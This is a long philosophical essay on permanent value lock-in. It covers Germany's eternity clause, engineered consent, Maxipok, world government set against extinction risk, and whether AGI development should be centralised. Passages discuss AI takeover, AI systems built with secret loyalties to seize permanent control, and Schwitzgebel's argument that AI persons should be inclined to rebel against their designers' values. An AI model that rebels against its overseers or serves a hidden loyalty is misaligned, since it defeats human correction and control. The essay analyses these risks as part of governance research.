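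Invented scores show how much these responses differ. Suppose a trillion people will live unless humanity dies out. Each has a freedom score of 100 in an open future, 60 under a comfortable permanent regime and 5 under a harsh one, and a score of 20 counts as enough freedom. Adding up the square roots of the scores, instead of the scores themselves, gives priority to people with less freedom.

| Future | Sum of freedom (trillions) | Sum of square roots (trillions) | Do the founders dominate later people? | Do later people have too little freedom? |
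|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 | 10 | No | No |
| Comfortable permanent regime | 60 | 7.7 | Yes | No |
| Harsh permanent regime | 5 | 2.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | No | No |

If promoting freedom were all that mattered, even the harsh regime would be better than extinction. Giving priority to the least free raises that regime's value from 5% to 22% of the open future's. This result is odd for a theory of freedom, and it arises because, as Schmidt notes in passing, most measures of freedom have no negative values, so no regime can be oppressive enough to count as worse than nothing. He suggests a critical level for freedom, like the one some philosophers use for welfare. If that level were 20, subtracting its square root from each person's total would give the harsh regime a value of about −2.2 trillion, so extinction would be better. The comfortable regime would still be worth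 3.3 trillion.

Respect for freedom gives nearly the opposite ranking. The harsh regime wrongs a trillion people by leaving each with too little freedom, while a sudden and painless extinction wrongs none of the people it prevents from existing. The comfortable regime leaves everyone with enough, so the only possible complaint against it is that the founders reduced people's freedom without justification. Like Kumar, Schmidt allows such duties to be owed to types of people, so Martin's doubts about Kumar apply here too.

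Gosseries finds it strange to care so much whether the dead rule. If people are entitled to a say only when they are being ruled, future people would be entitled to a say about a law on the colour of their ice cream, but not about whether humanity survives. He compares forbidding people to enter an island with destroying the island, which keeps them out far more reliably. This is a good objection to using subjection to measure how much a decision matters. A republican can accept it and still hold that Lena and her neighbour have a complaint about being ruled, because that complaint isn't meant to explain why destroying the island is wrong.

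## Is lock-in still wrong if the values are good or everyone approves?

The equivalence argument assumes that making correction impossible wrongs future people in itself. Lena's case can't test this assumption because the ban on gene therapy will kill her, which would be reason enough to object even if people repealed the ban a year after her death. A better test is a permanent rule that seems to have no fault other than its permanence.

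Suppose the founders of a world government permanently ban slavery and torture. Later generations may amend every other rule, and AI systems intervene only if someone tries to enslave or torture another person. If the ban has no flaws, later generations have nothing to correct and lose only the power to bring slavery or torture back.

It is hard to see how a permanent ban on slavery could wrong people who later wanted to allow it. A majority that voted to enslave a minority would wrong its victims however fair the vote was, so no majority has a right to do it. A contractualist would add that a would-be slave owner can object only that the ban deprives him of unpaid labour, which is a far weaker objection than a slave would have to a principle that allowed slavery.

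People who thought slavery was natural would have seen no danger in protecting it forever, and people today may be just as mistaken about something else. If people entrenched a rule because they were certain it was right, it would be just as hard to repeal if they were wrong.

Even a faultless ban, such as one on slavery, could give people grounds for complaint because of how the founders enforce it. If a gentle man had to wear a device that would stun him for trying to hit anyone, he would lose no option he wanted or had a right to, but he could reasonably ask who controls the device and what else it can do. Machines able to stop every future majority from restoring slavery would have to be stronger than any army those majorities could raise, and they could enforce almost any other rule just as well. Anyone who could redirect them would dominate everyone else, however good the original rule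 was.

### A clause that nobody may amend

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has had a rule of this kind since 1949. According to *Inviolable*, a short online guide to the Basic Law from Tatsachen über Deutschland, amendments need two-thirds majorities in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. But Article 79(3), which lawyers call the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The clause also protects the division of the country into states and their part in making federal law.

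The eternity clause still constrains governments. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on the Treaty of Lisbon, which reformed the European Union. Schonberger (2009) explains in *Lisbon* that the court based its argument essentially on the clause, and that Germany could not complete ratification until its domestic legislation met the court's requirements. The court used a text from 1949 to limit what parliament could do sixty years later about a union that did not exist in 1949. On the Mediated Subjection View, the people who wrote the clause were still ruling Germans to some extent.

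Germany's constitution permanently protects both human dignity and the division of the country into states. A German who wants to abolish the states has a better complaint against this permanence than one who wants to abolish protection for human dignity, because reasonable people disagree about federalism and a country can be just with or without it. A permanent rule on such a question takes away a choice that later people had a right to make, even if the founders chose well. So permanence can wrong people when the rule itself isn't a mistake, but whether it does seems to depend on what the rule covers.

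Germany's eternity clause falls well short of lock-in. Under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, although lawyers disagree about whether a new one could drop the protected principles. Human officials could also stop upholding the clause. AI enforcement could stop the people from replacing the constitution and officials from abandoning the clause.

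Gosseries argues in *Constitutions and Future Generations* that the more firmly a constitution guarantees later people's rights, the less freedom each generation has to make its own rules by a simple majority. Jefferson and Paine worried about this loss of freedom, while a modern environmentalist may see only the protection.

In *Generational Sovereignty*, Gosseries (2016) distinguishes a generation's jurisdictional sovereignty, roughly its authority to make its own laws, from its effective sovereignty, roughly what it can achieve in practice. He argues that most of the proposed institutions he examines for protecting future generations would distribute effective sovereignty more fairly while restricting jurisdictional sovereignty only a little. A permanent ban on slavery might do the same. Later majorities would lose the power to legalize slavery, but the people they might have enslaved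 would keep control of their lives.

The philosopher Alessandro Ferrara defends entrenchment differently. According to Pellegrino (2025), Ferrara's *Sovereignty Across Generations* treats a constitution as the joint work of past, present and future generations, which limits any one generation's power to amend it. On this view, the eternity clause stops living Germans from damaging something they share with people not yet born. Pellegrino objects that this privileges founders, because only they can define a political community without being bound by an earlier generation. Founders with loyal AI systems would have a much greater privilege, since later generations would inherit a constitution they could not change. Gosseries also rejects Ferrara's view, arguing that there are grounds other than democratic legitimacy for dealing with constitutions that change too often.

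### Rules with an expiry date

Founders who want to protect later people without ruling them could use sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses on a fixed date unless people renew it. Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. A sunset clause would let people reconsider a limit on carbon emissions once technology had changed, but it seems perverse for a ban on torture, because torture would become legal whenever a divided parliament missed the deadline. Sunset clauses also discourage slow projects. A company has less reason to spend 40 years developing cleaner fuels if the law that makes them worthwhile may lapse after 19 years.

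Periodic conventions avoid the problem of missed deadlines. An assembly has to meet at fixed intervals to consider amendments, but the old rules stay in force unless it agrees on new ones. About fourteen American states have a milder version in which the legislature must regularly ask voters whether to call a convention.

Critics reply that compulsory conventions also bind later people, who may be happy with their constitution and prefer to spend their time on other things. A convention held on a fixed schedule may attract less public debate than one that follows years of campaigning for a particular change. Conventions also can't obtain everyone's consent. If they meet every 19 years, someone who turns 18 the year after one will be 36 at the next, and may then be outvoted.

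Still, a convention gives people a real opportunity to change the rules, which seems to matter more than whether they consented to those rules. Almost nobody has consented to the laws they were born under, yet few people think this alone wrongs them.

The opportunity to change bad rules also puts good ones at risk. Finnveden and colleagues warn in *AGI and Lock-in* that highly stable institutions could entrench bad values or prevent progress. But they also point out that some disasters, such as the use of weapons that could bring down civilisation, must not happen even once, and that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from ever locking in bad values. Even a small yearly chance of lock-in adds up over time, so a society that refuses to make anything permanent may only be leaving the choice to whoever is least reluctant to do so.

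### Citizens designed to approve

A regime might lock in far more than a few basic rights and still have every subject's support. MacAskill expects something like this from a dictatorship after AGI. In the Forethought essay, he contrasts it with *The Handmaid's Tale*, in which many people secretly dislike the regime. Rulers who could choose their subjects' preferences would not need surveillance, because they would know that nobody would ever rebel.

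Imagine that such a regime governs well. Tomas has good friends, plays the cello and argues about football. He sincerely approves of the constitution, because the engineers who designed his brain made sure he would. Nobody has coerced him, and he would vote to keep the regime if anyone held a vote.

Philosophers call a milder version of this problem adaptive preferences. People may stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in Aesop's fable who fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A woman whose country bars girls from school may say that she never wanted an education, but her contentment is poor evidence that the ban is fair. Still, adapting isn't always a mistake. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess has not deceived herself, and it can be insulting to dismiss what people say they want. One test is whether the preference would survive if the missing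 option became available. The fox's preference would probably fail this test, because he would eat the grapes if they fell within reach.

Tomas's approval would pass this test, since he would still prefer his own constitution after years in a freer country, but only because the engineers ruled out any other reaction. Approval is evidence that a regime is good only if people are more likely to approve of a good regime than a bad one. If Tomas would approve no matter what his rulers did, his approval is no evidence either way. The engineers could instead have made him approve only while the regime treated people well. His approval would then be informative, but it would still depend on the engineers' idea of good treatment.

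In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers AI systems that matter morally and want only to serve people. He assumes that they are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, never have to act immorally and could leave whenever they liked. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves. He considers this a strong reason not to create them, though other reasons could outweigh it.

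Part of Bales's argument is that all of a servant's desires depend on somebody else's. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room. He compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to entertain. Bales thinks both the wife and the servant lack self-respect, because they don't respond properly to their own value. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Tomas, whose love of the cello has nothing to do with his rulers. He could have plenty of self-respect in everything except politics.

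Bales also objects to the way servants acquire their desires. He uses a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele about two graduate students, Ann and Beth. Ann works very hard and Beth doesn't, so the dean hypnotises Beth to make her more like Ann. The two now have similar minds, but only Ann seems autonomous. On Mele's account, an influence compels someone if it implants a desire they are practically unable to shed. The engineers did this to Tomas. But people may also be born unable to shed their desires for food and warmth, and Bales accepts that they are still autonomous because they have so many other desires. By the same reasoning, Tomas could be autonomous in most of his life.

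Even if people form their other attitudes freely, their approval can't justify the regime's rule, because engineers implanted that approval. If a salesman hypnotises a customer into wanting a particular car, her signature on the contract isn't valid consent, even if she still chooses her friends and her job freely.

Bales prefers to explain the wrong in such influences as a lack of respect. Designers disrespect a being's agency when they make the being a tool for their own purposes. If the rulers wanted Tomas to approve because his approval kept them safe, they used him as a tool. They might instead have wanted only to make him happy. Bales suspects that designers can choose someone's goals without impairing autonomy if they have that person's flourishing in mind and leave substantial freedom to decide how to pursue those goals. Kind rulers could meet the first condition, but their design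 gave Tomas no such freedom in politics. Good implanted values would not be enough either, since Bales thinks that even an AI designed to want only to promote the good would have impaired autonomy.

In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that any AI with humanlike moral status should tend to reconsider its designers' values and be inclined to rebel against oppression. He thinks the same of children, who must be free to adopt values that their parents and society find obnoxious. His argument applies even to a case MacAskill describes in which there is no dictator, but each generation designs its successors to share the prevailing morality. The children might all receive admirable views, but they would have no chance to reject them.

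Schwitzgebel concedes that classical utilitarians will probably disagree with him, because a world full of delighted servants contains much pleasure and little suffering. On the total view, engineered approval could also make a permanent regime better, since contented subjects are happier than frustrated ones. Even if engineering their approval wrongs them, it may not make the outcome worse.

The non-identity problem also arises here, because Tomas would not have existed without the engineers. Bales replies that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table may wrong her without harming her. But she already exists, so a closer example is the philosopher Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery. Bales thinks they act wrongly even if the child's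 life as a slave is better than never existing. The comparison is imperfect, because slavery does many other bad things to the child, while Tomas has a good life. Anyone who thinks the engineers wronged Tomas must believe they owed him the chance to judge the constitution for himself, even though he will never miss having it.

### Making openness permanent

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might be good if only a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, could change it. Founders could go further and make permanent only the rule that nobody may ever make change impossible. AI systems would prevent coups, cancelled elections, unamendable laws and engineered citizens, and leave all other decisions to the people alive at the time.

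A permanent ban on lock-in seems to take very little from later people, who lose only the power to deprive their successors of the choices they have themselves. Countries that forbid people to sell themselves into slavery impose a similar limit, because the sale would use one free choice to end nearly all the others. If no generation has a right to rule those that follow, the ban takes away nothing that anyone was entitled to.

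But if a majority can repeal the rule, it gives no protection against a majority that wants to make its own values permanent. If nobody can repeal it, the founders have permanently settled one question to keep the others open. The AI systems would also need a definition of what counts as closing off change. Building a dam, letting a language die out and settling another star system may all be irreversible, and any instructions about which to prevent would reflect the founders' own views about what is worth keeping.

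Values can also become fixed through gradual agreement. Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that grows more confident of its values over hundreds of years of reflection, until it is very unlikely to depart far from them, even though it never decided to lock them in. If the AI systems allowed this, openness would disappear without anyone breaking the rule. To prevent it, the systems would have to sustain disagreement artificially, which is no better than engineering approval.

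In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that it would be best to remove the risk of value lock-in altogether, partly because nobody would then feel pressure to lock in their own values first. If lock-in is going to happen anyway, he would like the values that guide the future to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, grants that MacAskill means well, but objects that he and his movement are presuming to legislate for humanity without authority from living or future people. Schliesser adds that preserving a plurality of values is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which would mean tolerating people who are closed-minded or dislike taking moral risks.

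Schliesser draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks people's basic interest is in not having to act against their conscience, rather than in choosing their own ends. If a permanent rule required a religious community that believes doubt is a sin to teach its children to doubt, its members would have much the same complaint as liberals under a permanent theocracy. They would have less to complain about if the rule only stopped them from making their faith irrevocable for other people, because they could still live and die without doubting, as long as their children could leave. Schliesser's criticism is therefore stronger against trying to make people open-minded than against keeping institutions open. But even open institutions are not neutral to a parent who thinks children who leave the faith will be damned.

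### Three wrongs that can come apart

A permanent regime can wrong its subjects through bad rules that deny them something they have a right to, such as Lena's treatment. It can also wrong them by settling a question they were entitled to decide, which it has no authority to do, or by manufacturing their consent. A regime can commit some of these wrongs without the others.

| Permanent arrangement | Bad content | Lack of authority | Manufactured consent |
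|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on gene therapy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on slavery and torture | No | Probably not, if nobody can misuse the enforcement | No |
| Federal system that works well | No | Yes | No |
| Tomas's regime | No | Yes, because his approval cannot supply it | Yes |
| Ban on closing off change | Perhaps, for those whose consciences it offends | Perhaps, in deciding what must stay open | No |

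Preventing people from correcting what is locked in does not seem wrong in itself. It can make something bad last, and it can take away a decision people were entitled to make. But if what is locked in is right and nobody was entitled to change it, making it permanent seems to wrong no one. The premise that ending correction always wrongs future people is therefore too broad.

The three wrongs also need different remedies. If a ruling council repealed the ban on gene therapy without consulting anyone, Lena would live but still have no say in how the council governed her. Giving everyone a vote would give them a say, but they might vote to keep the ban. Neither remedy would do much for Tomas, who would vote as the engineers intended. The engineers could edit his mind again to let him doubt the constitution, but he would not agree to the operation.

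## What if preventing extinction makes lock-in more likely?

A world government strong enough to prevent extinction might also be strong enough to rule forever. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates this conflict with a scenario called Strong World Government. In this scenario, bioweapons are so advanced that a small terrorist group could kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments unite, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

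MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. If b means carrying on as before and x means taking the action, the change in expected value is

[P(x) − P(b)] × K(b) + P(x) × [K(x) − K(b)].

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from making a catastrophe more or less likely. The rest is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens. If a future without the world government has a value of 1, uniting has an existential impact of (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, so it lowers expected value by 0.04. In 99 cases out of 100, humanity would have survived anyway, and uniting only loses 5% of the future's value.

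The loss is this large only because it is permanent. Suppose the government keeps its authoritarian powers forever with probability q and otherwise gives them up after a few centuries. Those few centuries hardly matter if humanity lasts for millions of years, so the trajectory impact is −0.05q, and the plan breaks even when q is 20%. The break-even point changes greatly if the danger or the regime is worse. The 80% loss in the table assumes the comfortable regime discussed earlier, whose subjects' lives were worth 10, compared with 50 for free lives.

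| Extinction risk removed | Value lost if the regime is permanent | Chance of permanence at which uniting breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 80% | 1.25% |
| 10% | 5% | None, since uniting is better even if the regime is certain to be permanent |
| 10% | 80% | 12.5% |

The case also assumes that the danger lasts only a century. If terrorists posed a 1% risk in every century, humanity's chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be about 94%, so a guaranteed future worth 95% as much would be better. But people could delay the decision, accepting one century's risk while they looked for a vaccine and uniting later if they failed to find one.

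People alive at the time might refuse for reasons unrelated to the distant future. If the 5% loss applied to their own lives, each would give up 5% of the value of their remaining life to avoid at most a 1% chance of losing all of it. The regime's eventual fall would not improve this bargain for anyone who died before it happened.

### Bostrom's rule of thumb

Bostrom proposed a rule, which he called Maxipok, for people who want to do as much good as possible from an impartial point of view. They should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A 5% loss is far too small to count as a catastrophe, so the world government raises the probability of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%. Someone who followed Maxipok would therefore choose the world government, even though it lowers expected value.

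Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and he said it works best if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call a strict version of this idea Dichotomy. It holds that the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing people do can bring about a future in between.

If Dichotomy were true, a future worth 95% of the best would be almost impossible. The world government could then lower expected value by 5% only by making a nearly worthless future about five percentage points more likely. That added existential risk would be larger than the 1% risk from terrorists, so followers of Maxipok would reject the government too. Maxipok therefore gives bad advice in this case only if there are futures between the nearly worthless and the best.

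### Do good societies converge?

One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to ideal. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, where a passing object either falls into a planet's orbit or escapes. On this view, a society that achieved 1% of the possible value would eventually reach 90%, while one that fell short of some threshold would drift towards zero value.

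They reply with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally best and not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Even without a dictator, people might never discover what is best, or might inherit decisions that stop them from acting on it. Cultural evolution could push every society in the same direction, but people who understood this pressure could coordinate to resist it.

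A more ingenious argument for convergence relies on people getting less satisfaction from each extra unit of money they spend on themselves. Suppose someone's satisfaction is 100 × ln(x) + 0.001 × y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes. This person cares very little about morality. But once x reaches 100,000, spending another unit on themselves adds less satisfaction than spending it on a moral cause, so they give away everything beyond that. With a billion units to spend, they give away 99.99%. If future people are rich enough, even a weak wish to do good could lead them to spend nearly all their money on moral causes.

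However, some selfish desires can never be satisfied. A person might want to live for as long as possible, or to own as many galaxies as possible. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who spend on moral causes may also be wrong about morality, and could fill the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist. The argument makes it likely that ideals will shape the future more than selfish desires will, but it gives no reason to expect those ideals to be right.

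### When only the best is good enough

Dichotomy could also be true if the best uses of resources were vastly better than all the others. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that generates the most pleasure per joule of energy. A civilisation that made something a thousand times less valuable would achieve almost nothing by comparison, even if life there seemed very pleasant to its citizens.

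The relevant comparison is between the best uses of matter and the uses that future people are likely to choose. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless compared with the best, but this proves little. Almost no possible arrangements of metal and rubber are cars, yet General Motors reliably makes cars.

The evidence about this is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their next most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too. Both could be true if pleasure levels off within one kind of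 experience while some kinds are far better than others.

MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a thought experiment in which someone chooses either ten years as good as the best moments of their life so far, or three days of the best experience possible followed by nearly ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. For the two options to be worth the same, each of the three days would have to be about 1,200 times as good as a day in the ten years. Most people would probably take the ten years, or at least hesitate, but they may be unable to imagine the three days. Evolution made agony easier to produce than joy, because an animal can lose its whole future in a minute but can rarely gain as much in that time. Beings with a different history might feel joys as strong as the worst human pain. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right.

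The essay discusses another defence, that there is a low limit to how good a future can be and most surviving societies would come close to it. This defence fails if there is no matching limit to how bad a future can be.

### Futures in between

MacAskill and Assadi raise two objections to Dichotomy that apply however someone defends it. The first is that different groups may control different parts of space. If a group that makes valorium holds 30% of the star systems and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth 30% of the best possible one. Raising that group's share to 31% would add about as much expected value as reducing the risk of extinction by three percentage points, but would barely change the risk of existential catastrophe.

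This objection is most convincing when there are only a few groups. If thousands of groups divided up the galaxy, their successes and failures would tend to average out, and changing one group's share would make little difference. Surviving until the division might then matter most. But a rule that bound every group, such as legal protection for digital minds, could still raise the average.

Their other objection concerns uncertainty. Someone who thinks Dichotomy is 50% likely, and expects futures of every quality if it is false, should expect many futures in the middle. The exception is if the best futures would be enormously better given Dichotomy than without it, in which case Dichotomy could dominate the calculation even if it were unlikely.

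MacAskill and Assadi think reasoning this way goes too far. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the best uses of resources are 10 times as good as ordinary ones, 9% confident that they are 1,000 times as good, 0.9% confident that they are 100,000 times as good, and so on. These possibilities contribute 9, 90 and 900 to the expected value, and each later one contributes ten times as much as the one before. The total grows without limit and is determined by the least likely hypotheses, so a defence of Maxipok that depends on it is not very reassuring.

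Some readers of the essay think it attacks a stronger claim than Maxipok needs. On a weaker form of Dichotomy, most harmful lock-ins would leave the future with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had. These lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so a follower of Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. Suppose the world government had a 6% chance of locking in a regime that kept only 10% of the future's value. This would lower expected value by about 5%, as in the original case, but followers of Maxipok would now see a 6% risk of catastrophe if the world united and a 1% risk if it didn't, so they would refuse to unite.

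This weaker claim is easier to believe, but it has exceptions. If a good civilisation and a worthless one permanently divided space evenly, half the value would remain. Many tolerable regimes would also keep half the value, if freedom is only part of what makes life good. Followers of Maxipok would ignore the difference between losing half the future's value and losing none.

Defenders can also say that a rule of thumb can sometimes give the wrong answer and still be better than the alternatives. MacAskill and Assadi's alternative, to avoid bad lock-ins and improve any that occur, is much harder to apply. The United States, China and Russia might all agree not to destroy the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should shape it permanently. A country that tried to settle the matter alone could cause the lock-in it feared.

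### Surveillance and world government

The economist Caplan worried about this conflict long before the debate about AGI. He has argued that the example of freer countries cost Soviet party members their faith in communism. In a 2005 post on the economics website Econlib, he argued that totalitarian rulers can't hide this example from their likely successors, who have to learn about the outside world if the regime is to keep up with its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could raise its next leaders in ignorance. He concluded that any movement towards world government was the greatest political danger.

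Three years later, in another Econlib post (2008), Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He was particularly frightened by the possibility that people would exaggerate the danger of some global disaster, unite to prevent it and so create a worse one. He wrote that countries whose governments did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich anyway, while some governments that waged "total war" on it starved their people.

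People deciding whether to unite would need to know the probability that a world government would become totalitarian, which the 5% figure doesn't measure. A regime could also last a thousand years without being permanent. Caplan's advice also assumes that the danger of extinction is small. He said that of the disasters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which includes his chapter on totalitarianism, only nuclear war gave him pause, and he doubted that AI was a greater threat to his life than air travel. Uniting to prevent extinction is clearly a mistake if the risk is one in a million, but if the risk is 10%, his examples from the history of poverty are less relevant, because a country that mishandles poverty can try again.

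According to a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. A strong world government might therefore stop the terrorists it was looking for but still fail to prevent extinction because nobody dared to report a different danger. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* points out that people can now escape bad policies by moving to another country, but would have nowhere to go under a world government.

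Bostrom made the best-known argument for the opposite side in 2019. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that would by default devastate any civilisation that discovered it. If people could make nuclear weapons from glass, metal and batteries, for example, somebody would probably destroy a city every few days. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

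He doubted that persuasion could solve the problem. If one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty, about 8,000 people would do so today. Halving that number would leave 4,000, and one might be enough. He thought that only extremely effective policing could stop individuals, and only effective global governance could stop states. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI watched for suspicious behaviour and alerted human officers. This would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output.

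These are also the tools a permanent regime would need. Bostrom acknowledged that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress by preventing experiments with alternatives. He did not say whether the benefits outweighed these dangers, but he warned against waiting for proof that a black ball existed, since the system might take years to build and could come too late.

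*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that a defence less oppressive than surveillance might provide the same protection. Vaccines or protective equipment could make a biological weapon harmless without anyone having to watch the people who might use it. In the discussion of that essay, a defender replies that Bostrom never presented surveillance as a complete solution. He said there is a reason to want it, and that the reason is only as strong as the hypothesis is likely. The objection is still useful, because protective equipment would lower the risk of extinction without giving anyone more power over others. It would help less against easily made nuclear weapons, because there is no equivalent of a vaccine for them.

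### One AI project or several?

Governments may face a similar choice over AI sooner than over a world state. If many companies and countries race to build AGI, each has a reason to neglect safety, but if only one project builds it, whoever controls that project might control everything else.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model the race mathematically in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. When the market for AGI is small enough, firms expect to gain from building it. Above a critical size, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The model implies that people can sometimes be better off if firms merge, if firms can make binding commitments, or if a cautious public project enters the race. But mergers also leave fewer developers able to check one another.

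Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines this problem. A single Western project would have no Western rivals to race, but China might respond by speeding up its own work. Fewer projects would be easier to protect from spies, though one large project would be a more tempting target. Centralising would more clearly concentrate power, because the project would have more resources and close ties to the US government, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. Someone could more easily build secret loyalties into its systems and use them to seize permanent control. Rules could limit the project's powers, but without competitors it could later ignore them. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, and they say no one should be very confident that it would be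 good.

It's hard to be confident whether a single project would be better than several, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that with several projects, there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover that leaves a worthless future. If there is no takeover, there is a 5% chance of a permanent dictatorship worth 20% as much as a free future. The expected value is then 0.90 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.864. If a single project cuts the chance of takeover to 8% but raises the chance of dictatorship to 8%, the expected value is 0.92 × (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.2) = 0.861, almost the same. If the dictatorship were worth half as much as a free future, a single project would be slightly better. Nobody can estimate any of these numbers to within a few percentage points.

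Another Forethought note, *AGI and World Government* (2026), argues that the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm every other country without bloodshed, and would then decide how much power to give back. Governments could choose whether to create Strong World Government, but in this scenario they might not find out about the world government until it already existed.

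In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), Forethought tentatively favours a joint project by nine democracies. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders, so the United States could block them but not make them alone. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and all their leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Forethought lists the concentration of power among its main worries.

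*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for building an "off switch" for dangerous AI development and then halting that development. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in the other government responses it compares, which include light regulation and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's projects. A halt could also delay lock-in by AI, but countries would have to inspect one another's computers for as long as it lasted, and somebody would have to decide when to end it.

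People are also having this argument in ordinary politics. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a few months earlier, disagrees, arguing that people make the same case for central control of every powerful new technology. Both sides fear unaccountable power, Ackerman from companies and R Street from the state.

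### Survival or better futures?

In March 2025, users of the EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective altruism, spent a week debating whether an extra person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by improving futures in which "we" survive. The organisers defined "we" as all intelligent life that began on Earth, including digital minds.

Under that definition, most work to stop AI from killing people counted as improving the future, as MacAskill pointed out in a comment collected on the page for *Existential Choices Debate Week*. An AI that killed every human could still build a civilisation of its own, and intelligent life from Earth would then have survived. One participant found this so far from the ordinary meaning of extinction that he ignored the definition when he voted.

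In the *Discussion Thread*, several people who favoured preventing extinction said that nobody knew how to reliably improve the distant future. The effects of most reforms fade, while extinction is permanent. Another argument was based on moral uncertainty. Many hopes for the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago look bad today, so people should be wary of imposing their own. Survival, however, is desirable under nearly every moral view. Preventing extinction would also attract broader support. But moral uncertainty seems to be a reason to keep the future open as well as to keep humanity alive, and people could campaign against permanent regimes without choosing anybody's ideals.

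People on the other side doubted that survival would be good. Humans might treat digital minds as they now treat farm animals, and some participants thought the future would contain more suffering than happiness. One argued that even people who see no value in creating happy lives should prioritize improving the future, because preventing extinction helps the billions who would otherwise die, while improving the future could affect astronomically many people if humanity survives. This argument contradicts the usual assumption that only someone who accepts the total view would care that much about the distant future. It works only if future people can benefit from changes that also affect who is born.

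A few participants rejected the choice between the two goals. Most work on AI safety or peace between the great powers affects both survival and what comes after it, so ranking the goals may not help people much in deciding what to do. This is a fair criticism of the debate, but it doesn't apply to Strong World Government or to a single AI project, where progress on one goal sets back the other.

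### Lowering both risks

MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, lists measures that might prevent lock-in. He warns that he has not examined them closely, that many may be harmful, and that some may conflict with preventing extinction.

One proposal is to distribute control over AI. Armies could buy their systems from several companies, different branches of government could oversee them, and allies of the United States could build more of the world's advanced chips so that no country could do without the others. MacAskill argues that sharing power could be in the leader's interest too, since a guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is better than an 80% chance of all of it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests leaving development to companies with shareholders around the world, under government rules.

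Dividing control of AI among more people helps when several of them would have to fail at once, but makes things worse when a single failure is enough. Suppose each AI project has a 2% chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe. Five independent projects together have a nearly 10% chance of causing one. Now suppose each project's leader has a 10% chance of attempting to seize permanent power. With one project, the chance of a coup is 10%, but if three of five leaders would have to take part, it is below 1%. Forethought's plan for a joint project tries to reduce both risks by requiring many founders to agree before anyone can use the model, while letting them stop it easily. But a founder might shut the project down for selfish reasons, or stalled decisions might let a less careful rival overtake it.

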